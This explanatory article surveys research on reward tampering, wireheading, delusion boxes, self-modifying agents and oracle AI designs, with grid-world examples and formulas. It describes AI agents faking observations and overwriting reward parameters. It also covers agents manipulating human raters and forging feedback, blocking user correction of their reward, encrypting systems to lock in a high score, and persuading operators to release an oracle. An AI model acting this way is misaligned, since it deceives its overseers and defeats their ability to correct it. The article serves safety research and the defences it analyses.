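# Reward Tampering and Code Manipulation, and the Oracle Designs Meant to Prevent Them

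## How a training signal reaches a learning system, and what an oracle is

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system inappropriately influences the process that produces its own reward. Many AI systems learn by reward. A program or a person scores what they do, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring runs on ordinary hardware and code, often with human judges, so a system with enough access could raise its score by changing the scoring instead of doing its task. It might also alter its own goal or learning code. An oracle is an AI system that is only allowed to answer questions. Researchers proposed oracles as a way to use a very capable system without letting it act freely in the world, and several oracle designs aim to remove either the chance to tamper or the reason for it.

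### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The state is the position of the agent and of every object, and the actions are moves to neighbouring squares. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there, so two diamonds and one rock give a reward of 1.

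A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of the agent taking each action in each state. An *episode* is one complete run, such as a game or a question with its answer. The agent's objective is the total reward over the episode. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the total is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. Because the total includes later rewards, an action that earns nothing now can still be worth taking if it leads to reward later. Examples include walking round behind a diamond and, in principle, walking over to the computer that counts the diamonds.

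Training changes the policy. In a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the policy is a neural network whose parameters, a very large set of stored numbers, fix the probability of each possible continuation. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained models with one of the oldest and simplest methods, called REINFORCE. In each round the model writes a response and receives a reward r. The training program subtracts a baseline b, a running average of past rewards, and calls the difference the advantage. It then adjusts the parameters θ:

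θ ← θ + η (r − b) ∇ log π(response | prompt)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the response, the gradient ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability, and η sets the step size. If the average reward so far is 0.6, a response that earns 0.9 has an advantage of +0.3 and becomes more likely, while one that earns 0.2 becomes less likely.

This rule takes only r from the outside world. It strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high r, whether the number reflected good work or an accident of the scoring, and whether or not the system has any concept of reward. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, notes that simple learning programs found their high-scoring tricks more or less by accident, and training then reinforced them. Whether a system trained this way comes to *want* reward is a separate and disputed question.

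### One reward, from the event to the update

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a cleaning robot as its running example. When the robot wipes up a spill, its camera turns light from the floor into an array of numbers. A program called the reward function uses the array to estimate how much mess is in view and returns a number, say 0.8, which the computer writes into memory. The learning program reads this number, subtracts the baseline and changes the parameters, which are themselves numbers stored on a disk or in a chip. In many current systems, people also rate or compare outputs, and a second neural network, called a reward model, learns from those ratings and takes the place of a handwritten reward function. The *reward process* is everything that turns events in the world into the number used for training, including the sensors, the reward function,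 the human feedback and the stored value.

Textbooks treat reward as something calculated outside the agent, where the agent can't change it at will, but this is a mathematical convention that hardware does not enforce. As Amodei and colleagues point out, even an abstract reward like the score in a board game has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions could interfere there. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) lists four places where an agent could interfere, which are the feedback that trains the reward model, the observation the model judges from, the code that implements it, and the machine register that holds the result. The robot could sway the people who rate it, hold a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera, edit the program, or overwrite the 0.8 with a 1. The parameters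 and the learning code at the end of the chain are also stored physically, and a system that could edit them could change itself directly.

In 2018 the known cases were curiosities, such as sequences of moves in Super Mario World that let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so that a game-playing agent could in theory program its own score. Leike and colleagues called such examples somewhat contrived and thought that good software practice might be enough to prevent them. The risk is less remote for AI agents that write software, because they routinely work with files and test programs. Rogero reports agents that exploit the tests that check their code.

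The *intended reward* is what the designers want to give for a state of the world, and the *observed reward* is the number that the system receives. When the robot holds up its picture of a clean floor, the intended reward is low and the observed reward is high, and training uses the observed one. Designers can rarely measure the intended reward, so they use stand-ins. Rogero's examples include user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed tests for working code.

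### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

*Reward hacking* is the broad term for gaining unintended reward by any route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress round it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players. The scoring program worked as its makers had written it, but they had chosen poorly what to count.

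*Reward tampering* is a narrower term, for cases where the system influences the reward process itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, works out how to forge one, and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum reward. The boat's designers could fix their problem by scoring race position, but a better reward function would not stop this agent, because it replaces whatever function it finds. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest a more accurate reward function when a system exploits a flawed one, while tampering may require stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback.

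The older term *wireheading* comes from neuroscience. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported on rats with electrodes implanted in their brains. The rats pressed a lever repeatedly for the electrical stimulation and, according to Everitt and colleagues, even forgot to eat and sleep. AI researchers borrowed the word but never agreed on what it covers. Amodei and colleagues use it to mean that an agent physically replaces its objective function, while Everitt and colleagues connect it chiefly with altering the reward program or its output. Africa and Ting apply it to any manipulation of the measurement and count it as a kind of reward hacking. Most of what older texts call wireheading is now called reward tampering.

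Reward tampering is not always clearly distinct from other kinds of reward hacking. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes. This edits no code, but it stops the reward function from receiving information about the floor. Everitt and colleagues would ask whether the link between the world and the observation has moved outside the range the designers intended. Turning its head also changes what the robot's camera sees, but that is within the intended range. Classifying a case therefore requires knowing what the designers intended as well as how the system works.

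### Oracles

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI", according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong. His early argument for oracles, in the mailing-list post *Re: Passive AI*, was that a wise user could ask one questions whose answers would make later steps safer, including how to handle the oracle itself. An unwise user might ask dangerous questions, but would presumably have built something unsafe anyway. Bostrom also thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to build a world-changing AI that was friendly from the start.

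Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) is the fullest early treatment of oracles. They were concerned that a system far more intelligent than people would have great power to direct the future, possibly toward flawed goals, and that giving it good goals had proved harder than expected. An oracle looks like a smaller problem because it acts on the world only by answering, but they found considerable challenges even in this narrow approach.

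Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, attribute the idea's lasting appeal to some researchers' hope that an oracle would let them bypass the immediate need to align an AI's values with human ones, and could then help them design safer autonomous systems. They distinguish this kind of oracle from a narrower one, a component that a larger system consults on a single subject, as a program might consult a computer algebra package. The safety debate concerns the first kind, which answers questions on any subject. A language model that only returns text to a user comes fairly close to this, but it is no longer an oracle once it can run commands or browse the web.

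### Answers are actions

Even if engineers build the box perfectly, so that only answers leave it, the AI can still affect the world through those answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) observe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. People act on what they read. A forecast that a share price will rise may lead investors to buy, which raises the price. A sufficiently skilled oracle might go much further and persuade its operators to give it more control. In a passage that Sarma and Hay quote, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an advanced oracle could guess each person's weaknesses and find the argument that makes its release seem both moral and profitable. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* raises the objection by asking whether the oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers and whether it cares about them as its users do.

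Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the danger with a very simple model. The oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode, but at least one eventually leads to the oracle's release, which brings the maximum possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward picks that output. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume that such an output exists, reasoning that a design that is safe in the worst case will be safe in milder ones, so the model is not evidence that one does. It does show that restricting a system to answering questions doesn't change its incentives.

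An oracle trained by reward can therefore raise its score in several ways besides answering well. It can influence the person who grades it, change the world so that a wrong answer comes true, or alter the grade if it has access to it. Africa and Ting tested a simple version of the last. They had language models grade their own answers to a task and used the grade as the reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1, and a model can award itself a 1 at every step, then choosing honest work even once loses at least 1 − r in expected reward compared with always taking the 1, however heavily future rewards are discounted.

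As the argument predicts, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, reached a reward of about 0.95 on one-sentence summaries of news articles while its accuracy, measured against reference summaries, was about 0.05. The same model trained on external scores reached an accuracy of about 0.20. The effect varied with the task and the model. Mistral-7B, another small model, kept an accuracy of 0.75 on single-digit arithmetic while still inflating its grades. The models did not have to break into anything, because the experimenters had given them the reward channel, but they separated the score from the quality of the answers only by producing text.

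### Opportunity and motive

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* when it can cause some event and that event increases its observed reward. A defence against tampering can target either condition.

Taking away the opportunity means making tampering impossible, or at least very hard. Designers can isolate the system from its scorer, encrypt the reward process, or limit the answers that an oracle may give. Like other security measures, these can be defeated by a single overlooked route. Amodei and colleagues recommend sandboxing the reward signal but do not expect such engineering to catch every bug. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will keep working as systems improve, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most barriers.

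Taking away the motive means leaving tampering possible but ensuring that it brings no reward. One oracle design, for instance, rewards only answers that nobody reads, so the system gains nothing by persuading a reader. In principle, this kind of defence does not weaken as the system grows more capable, because the system has no reason to use its extra skill to tamper. The safety claim depends on assumptions about what affects the reward and what the system is pursuing. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that maximise the reward as their designers defined it, and set aside the possibility that training produces a system with some other objective.

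The self-grading experiment includes a version of each defence. In one condition, Africa and Ting removed the opportunity to inflate grades by not asking for a self-grade. In another, the models still graded themselves but had no reward-based motive to inflate, because the reward came from the external score. On the summaries, self-grades in that second condition were still about 0.55 above accuracy, compared with about 0.92 when the self-grade was the reward. Separating the reward from the self-grade removed a good part of the inflation but left some overconfidence that the reward had not caused. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate its grades for a reason unrelated to the reward, such as influencing whether its developers deploy it.

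## Tampering with the reward function, its inputs and its feedback

Everitt and colleagues (2019, revised 2021) classify reward tampering by the part of the reward process that the system changes. In *reward-function tampering*, the system changes the code, parameters or output of the program that computes the reward. In *input tampering*, it leaves the program intact but feeds it false information about the world. In *feedback tampering*, it influences the people or data from which the designers learn or correct the reward function. The cleaning robot would do the first by overwriting the stored reward, the second by holding up the picture of a clean floor, and the third by swaying its raters. Researchers still use these categories. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a study of rewards that stop rising once an internal need is met, cites the distinction between function and input tampering.

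### One diamond and two rocks

On the grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds, the reward depends on the state Sₜ at step t and on some adjustable numbers Θ (capital theta), called reward parameters. The observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ stands for the parameters stored in the computer at that step. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ∗), where Θ∗ stands for the parameters that the designers want. An agent can raise its observed reward by changing either the state or Θₜ, but changing Θₜ does not by itself affect the intended reward.

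In the grid there are two parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks:

R = Θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + Θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area

Each parameter is either −1 or +1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Suppose the programmer swapped them. Two squares of the grid represent the computer memory that holds the parameters, and the agent flips a parameter by stepping on its square. The user can also correct the parameters. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, the agent does best in each case by filling the goal area as follows.

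| Case | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps the faulty reward | −1 | +1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| The user corrects the reward | +1 | −1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| The agent sets both parameters to +1 | +1 | +1 | One diamond and two rocks | 3 | −1 |

Tampering earns the agent the most reward. It also leaves the user slightly better off than the faulty reward did, because the agent happened to repair the diamond parameter, but the result is still well short of what the user wanted. The correction gives the user the best outcome but earns the agent the least reward. If the user makes it while two rocks are in the goal area, the observed reward immediately drops from 2 to −2, and even after the agent has removed the rocks and fetched the diamond, it earns only half of what it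 earned before. An agent that maximises observed reward therefore has a reason to prevent the correction as well as to flip the diamond parameter. One proposed remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that a later change earns it nothing.

The agent also loses no reward by detouring to the diamond parameter, because the rocks stay where they are and it keeps receiving 2 per step for them while it walks. Tampering therefore increases its total reward unless the episode is too short for it to flip the parameter and push the diamond in.

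Everitt and colleagues also imagine a program that administers a computer system and earns reward for the system's performance and integrity. While inspecting a suspicious process, it finds a variable in memory that rises and falls exactly with its reward. It finds that changing the variable can push its reward far above the normal range, then starts encrypting the whole system with its own key so that nobody can lower the number again. An agent can also learn of such a shortcut by accident while exploring. If the grid agent learns to predict reward from experience and crosses the parameter squares a few times, it may come to predict high reward for flipping them and then plan to do so.

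### Reading a causal influence diagram

To find out where a reason to tamper could arise, Everitt and colleagues draw a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of decisions, events and rewards in which an arrow runs from each item to whatever it directly affects. Arrows into a decision have a slightly different meaning, because they show what the agent knows when it decides. In the grid, the agent's action A₁ affects both the next state S₂ and the next parameters Θ₂, and both of these affect the reward R₂. The diagram therefore contains two paths from the action to the reward:

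A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The agent can earn reward along the upper path by moving rocks and diamonds, as the designers want, or along the lower path by tampering. An agent can only influence what lies downstream of its actions, and it only has a reason to do so if a reward lies further downstream. Tampering with a variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a path from an action to a reward. Designers can remove the motive to tamper by removing every such path.

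A path can exist even when the agent has no motive to use it. If the reward function already gives the maximum in every state, the lower path is still there but the agent gains nothing by using it. The same is true of the very short episode, which has the same arrows. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of the test for problems with a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. The agent has no reason to control a variable if no path runs through it, whatever numbers and probabilities are assigned to the diagram. If there is a path, at least one assignment gives the agent a reason, but that assignment may not describe the agent's actual situation.

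*Agent Incentives* illustrates the idea with a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing users' opinions, which affect later clicks. The designers want the direct effect but don't want the system to polarise its users. To isolate the effect through opinion, the analyst keeps the post fixed and asks how many clicks it would get if users held the opinions that a different post would have produced. If a neutral post gets 10 clicks but would get 15 from users swayed by a polarising post, the system can gain 5 clicks by changing opinions, so influencing opinion can be an instrumental goal.

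Sometimes every path from a variable to the reward passes through one of the agent's own later decisions. For example, the agent's observation at step 2 may affect the reward only by helping the agent choose its next action. The agent then has no reason to falsify the variable and may have a reason to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues use this refinement in several of their proposed remedies.

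The method depends on an accurate diagram, because a missing arrow can hide a motive. The grid diagram has no arrow from the reward parameters to the state of the world. That is reasonable for rocks and diamonds, but it would be wrong where other agents can read the parameters and respond to them, since changing its own reward function could then help an agent get a better deal. The analysis also assumes an agent capable enough to have learned the general structure of its surroundings, so it is a better guide to what very capable agents would have reason to do than to what a particular trained system will do.

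### False information about the world

In the version of the grid that Everitt and colleagues use for input tampering, the agent can't change the reward parameters, but the reward function now receives a view of only the agent's own square and the eight around it, instead of the whole grid. Two special squares add a fake diamond or a fake rock to this view, and the fakes move with the agent. The agent can visit the fake-diamond square until all nine squares of its view show diamonds, then walk to the goal area. The reward function counts diamonds there, although the agent has moved none.

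In a diagram, the path runs from the action to the settings that determine what the camera shows, then to the observation and the reward. The reward program works as written throughout.

In this grid, the agent sees through the same camera as the reward function, which gives it some reason to keep the view clear. It would do better to explore first and memorise the way to the goal area, because it can't see where it is going once the fakes cover its view. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that one completely and still see. A separate camera would therefore remove the one drawback of tampering here, even though it may look like a safeguard.

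Researchers have put pieces of tape on a stop sign that make a neural network classify it as a speed limit sign, although people still see a stop sign. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a factory robot could similarly stick coloured tape around a building until a neural reward function classified every box as being in its place.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) described the most general form of input tampering before this classification existed. It considers an agent with complete control over what it observes. A *delusion box* sits between the agent and the world and applies a function d to everything the world sends, and the agent observes only the result. At first, d leaves everything unchanged. At each step, the agent both acts on the world and gives the box a new program, so it can choose to observe anything it likes.

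Their agents are variations on AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected total value. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying the limits of agents that could run. The four agents differ in what they value and how they weigh the future.

The reinforcement-learning agent values a reward between 0 and 1 that it receives as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Ring and Orseau calculate that using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which assumes perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and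 possibly sooner. For an agent that expects an average of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

The goal-seeking agent receives a value of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal. Each step of delay halves that value. The agent uses the box to fake its observations when that is quicker than achieving the goal. Suppose the real goal takes ten steps, while faking takes three and works with probability P. Faking is then worth P/8 and the real goal at most 1/1,024, so faking is worth at least as much if P is 1 in 128 or higher.

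The prediction-seeking agent gets a value of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It has no reward channel to corrupt and no goal to achieve in the world, and of the four agents it is the closest to an oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts. It also uses the box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a book by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, restates the argument that the box's output is easier to predict than the environment's. The agent can program the box to show only zeros and then correctly predict zeros every time.

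Ring and Orseau also explain why this agent would find the box before learning much about the world. Each wrong prediction rules out hypotheses that together held at least half of the remaining probability. The number of mistakes the agent makes before settling on a hypothesis is therefore roughly the base-2 logarithm of one over that hypothesis's starting probability. A hypothesis that starts at 1 in 8 takes about three mistakes, and one that starts at 1 in 1,024 takes about ten. Many possible worlds, including the true one, contain a delusion box, so the hypothesis that a box exists starts with a higher probability than a full description of the true world. The agent therefore becomes confident about the box first, and after that the details of the world can only cause it to make prediction errors.

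An ordinary oracle has no such box, because its designers choose its inputs. The result still matters for oracles because it shows that rewarding accurate prediction gives a system no incentive to understand anything difficult. A forecasting oracle's safety depends on whether its answers can affect what it will later have to predict.

The knowledge-seeking agent values ruling out possible environments, so it gains most from observations it did not expect. The box can't give it many of these, since the agent wrote the program that produces them. Once the agent knows the box exists, it has little more to learn there, and using the box hides the real world from it. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that an idealised version of the agent, which already knows its environment, will not use the box consistently. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

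They propose the knowledge-seeking agent as perhaps the best basis for a general AI. Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), notes that their arguments fall short of complete proofs, and that an agent with such specialised values does not help a designer who wants an AI to do a particular job. Some practical learning systems resemble this agent in that they receive a reward for errors in their own predictions, to make them explore. *Satisfied, Not Solving* describes an experiment that gave one such agent a "noisy TV" and an action that changed the channel. The agent could get reward by changing the channel, which did nothing for its task, although some agents still ended up pursuing the task reward. Valuing surprise protects an agent from predictable delusions, but not necessarily from ones that keep surprising it.

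Ring and Orseau doubt that a deluded agent would be harmless once the environment can overwrite its program. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, but only as long as its program stays intact. Its best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can also watch for threats, because it has to falsify only the reward and can still observe everything else. The prediction-seeking agent is in a worse position, since watching for threats exposes it to observations that it may fail to predict.

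### Rewarding the history or the belief

Input tampering can increase reward because the reward function treats the latest observation as accurate. A *history-based reward* depends on everything the agent has observed and done so far. In the grid, this history includes the agent's visits to the fake-diamond square, so the reward function can subtract the fakes or penalise the visit. Designers don't have to add anything to the world, and they can in principle train such a function from human judgements of whole episodes.

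The reward function has to recognise the tampering, which is difficult. Its designers must either foresee each way of faking an observation or train the function well enough that it generalises to ways they did not foresee. Once the agent fully controls its observations, it can make them show anything, so the function has to detect the attempt from the genuine observations that came before. If the attempt leaves no trace in the recorded observations, the agent still gains reward by tampering.

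A *belief-based reward* depends on what the agent believes about the world. Hibbard proposed this approach, which he called model-based utility functions, in answer to the delusion box. The agent uses its observations to infer the state of the world, predicts the state each plan would lead to, and applies the reward function to that predicted state. Suppose it is choosing between pushing a diamond into the goal area and covering its camera with fake diamonds. It predicts that only the first plan would put a real diamond in the goal area, whatever the camera would show, so it pushes the diamond. In the diagram, the only paths from the observations to the reward now pass through the agent's own later decisions, so the agent benefits from a clear camera and has no reason to cover it.

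Everitt and colleagues stress that the scheme depends on the agent judging a plan by what it now believes will happen. If it used what it would later believe, it would have a reason to deceive its future self. They compare such self-deception to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers people the lasting belief that their lives are perfect. An agent that uses its present belief predicts that a false memory of diamonds would put no diamonds in the goal area, so it has no reason to give itself one.

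A harder problem in practice is attaching the reward to the right part of the agent's internal model, which the designers may be unable to read and which may change as the agent learns. The model may also not clearly separate diamonds from pictures of diamonds, since the agent needs to track both. If the reward is attached to diamonds and also to the pictures of them on the lens, the original problem returns. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a reward model on the agent's internal state and updating it as that state changes, but then the safety claim depends on human feedback. In some environments, no amount of data can distinguish the true state from a false one, because the corrupted observations fit both.

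An agent with belief-based rewards also needs an accurate model of the world. Hibbard agrees in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but argues that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may be shot while drying their hair. This is a fair reply about general competence, but it applies less to an agent whose model is accurate about almost everything and wrong only about what the reward refers to.

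A further weakness lies inside many agents, where one component predicts the world and another searches for plans with high predicted reward. The searching component often finds plans that exploit errors in the predictions. Everitt and colleagues say this doesn't contradict their result, which concerns the two components together. They expect it to be less dangerous than other tampering, since an agent that acts on wrong predictions usually just fails at its task.

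### Tampering with the feedback

When a reward model keeps learning from people's feedback, a user who sees the agent exploiting a loophole can mark the behaviour as bad. But the agent can also raise its reward by influencing the feedback.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that can get feedback from an expert, who truthfully reports what the user wants, or from a fool, who always answers "rock". The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it collects the item named in the latest feedback. The expert has already said that the user wants diamonds, and the agent has two actions left. An attempt to collect a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, while an attempt to collect a rock always succeeds. Trying for a diamond twice gives an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while visiting the fool and then collecting a rock gives a certain reward of 1. An agent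 that maximises observed reward therefore visits the fool and collects a rock, even though the user wants diamonds.

The fool is useful to the agent because the reward model in this example treats all feedback as accurate. One proposed remedy is to base the reward on the feedback people would have given if the agent had behaved safely.

Everitt and colleagues' other cases are less artificial. In one, a city government lets an AI learn residents' preferences through a website, and the AI finds that it can submit preferences itself. It approves its own actions, including these submissions, until the residents' views hardly count. In another, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds asks its user a leading question that promises a luxurious afterlife to people who choose rocks. The user still gives the answer, so the robot has not forged any feedback.

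### Which changes count as tampering

The leading question is hard to classify because users rate what the agent does, so its actions are bound to influence their feedback even when the system works as intended. A causal influence diagram has the same arrow from action to feedback whether the agent does good work, asks an honest question or manipulates its user.

The reward parameters in the grid raise the same difficulty. The diamond parameter changes from −1 to +1 both when the user corrects it and when the agent steps on the square to earn more reward. An agent could also cross the square by accident if the square lay on the shortest route to a rock. The computer's memory ends up the same in all three cases. Everitt and colleagues distinguish correction, tampering and accident by what caused the change, so the designers must state the conditions under which a reward function counts as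 the one they intended. A manufacturer might specify that the function may change only through updates its engineers have approved. A forged update would break this condition, but an approved one would not, even if it lowered the agent's reward.

Whether an act counts as tampering can depend on how the conditions for feedback are worded. The robot's leading question is allowed if the only condition is that the user enters the feedback personally, but it is tampering if the user must also have accurate information and be free from pressure. Designers who state no conditions have no settled way to decide. The conditions are themselves a specification, and a capable agent may find a form of influence that satisfies them but defeats their purpose.

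Input tampering has an unclear boundary too. In one experiment, people judged from a camera view whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to place the hand where it only appeared to be holding the object. Everitt and colleagues list this as input tampering, but also say input tampering can be seen as exploiting a reward function that fails to check whether its information is true. Africa and Ting set the boundary by asking whether the agent interfered with the measurement, or the measurement worked as designed but captured the goal badly. The camera and the judges were working normally, so by that test the agent's behavior looks more like exploiting a loophole, which a second camera angle might close.

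## Changing its own goal, decision procedure or code

An agent that can reach the computer it runs on may be able to change itself as well as its reward. *Self-modification* means that a system changes its own goal, decision procedure or learning code, whether or not it does so by editing a program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock. In both cases, the machine's own action changes how it behaves afterwards.

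### What an agent could change

The goal is whatever the agent uses to compare possible futures. Theorists often write it as a *utility function*, which assigns a number, here between 0 and 1, to each history of actions and observations. For a reinforcement learning agent, this number is the last reward received. An agent with access to its utility function could replace it with one that always returns 1.

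The agent could also keep its goal but replace its policy, perhaps with a faster program that makes the same choices, or accidentally with a broken one. In the 2016 model, a policy is a rule that maps the agent's whole history to its next action. Ordinary learning therefore doesn't count as self-modification, because a program that plays better after a thousand games is still following the rule it started with. Rewriting the learning rule does count, for example if the agent switches off its own exploration.

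Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that the world can also alter a real agent's memory, because that memory is part of the world. They show that in some environments such an agent can behave optimally only by choosing at random. For instance, an agent that can't remember which of two identical doors it has tried may be stuck for good if it always picks the left one.

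A year earlier, the same two researchers had studied agents that can modify their own code. The agents in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) are modelled on AIXI, the idealized agent of the delusion box, and the environment can read their code but not write it. To find out whether such agents would harm themselves, Orseau and Ring devised a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit. The agent can get a larger reward than any other action would bring, but only by modifying itself so that it can never again do anything except one default action (LessWrong, *Simpleton Gambit*).

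An agent that maximises reward accepts the offer of a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the offer is worth 10, while carrying on at an expected average of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The choice is good by the agent's own measure, though its designers lose a working agent. If the agent has misjudged the offer, it can no longer act to recover. Orseau and Ring's agents are mortal in this sense, since they can change their code so that it no longer pursues their goal.

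### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt and colleagues' 2016 model gives the agent even more freedom. At every step it chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. They deliberately overstate what a real agent could do, because an agent that refrains from harmful changes under these conditions would also refrain with less access.

Whether the agent refrains depends on how it values the future. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future event by the utility function it will have by then. An *ignorant* agent judges by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it changes. A *realistic* agent also judges by its present utility function, and it predicts what its modified self would actually do. If u₁ is the present utility function, u₂ and u₃ are the next ones, and h₁ and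 h₂ are the histories after one step and after two, the agents add up:

Hedonistic: u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + …

Ignorant and realistic: u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + …

The ignorant and realistic agents use the same sum but may expect different histories.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that resets its utility function to "return 1". Suppose two moves remain, the command works only alongside the first, and there is no discounting. The first move does not win the game. At the second, an agent that still values winning finds the winning move with probability 0.8, while an agent that values every outcome equally picks any legal move and wins with probability 0.1.

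| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting its goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | Either |
| Realistic | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent counts a full point for each step because it scores them with the new utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change because it expects to keep looking for the winning move afterward. If it rewrites its goal, its real chance of winning falls to 0.1.

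Everitt and colleagues prove that for a hedonistic agent, always choosing the utility function that returns 1 is optimal in every environment, because it earns the maximum possible total of 1/(1 − γ). After that, the agent may do anything. It may not care whether anyone shuts it down, but in the worst case it works only to survive and keep its inflated score. They also prove that for an ignorant agent, every self-modification has the same value as no modification, so it has no motive to tamper with itself but also no reason to avoid damage.

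If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function in the situations the agent actually reaches. Choosing a policy that would act badly after some possible observation has a lower expected value, so an optimal agent chooses another. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification, which would be hard to write without also forbidding useful changes.

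*Model-based Utility Functions* had already argued that an agent would not modify itself, but its agent makes such a change only if it strictly increases value. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties arbitrarily. Their result is more useful for safety because it covers all optimal policies, not just one well-behaved policy.

A realistic agent protects its goal, whatever that goal is. If the chess agent's goal is to receive reward from the chess program, it has no reason to reset its utility function, but it may well alter the program to report a win. It would also accept the Simpleton Gambit, since the offered reward is higher by its present standard. If its designers got the utility function wrong, it will resist their attempts to fix it. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want has a reason to turn itself into one that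 no longer learns, and that an agent may remove its own exploration, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

Protecting code can interfere with exploration in another way. Ring and Orseau studied agents whose programs the environment can rewrite, including one whose only aim is to keep its original code. They describe a world that deletes the program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this world likely enough, it never takes the action again, so it will not find out if the danger has passed.

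### Small mistakes can accumulate

The result for realistic agents assumes that the agent always picks the action with the highest expected value. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this. Their agent makes choices whose value, seen from the start, is within a small amount ε of the best. Without self-modification, its loss stays within ε at every later time too. With self-modification, the loss measured at step t can be as large as

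ε/γ^(t−1)

up to the most that the agent could possibly lose, 1/(1 − γ).

The reason is discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε at the start can adopt a policy that does badly much later. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44, and the maximum of 10 after 66, by which point the agent may be doing nothing useful.

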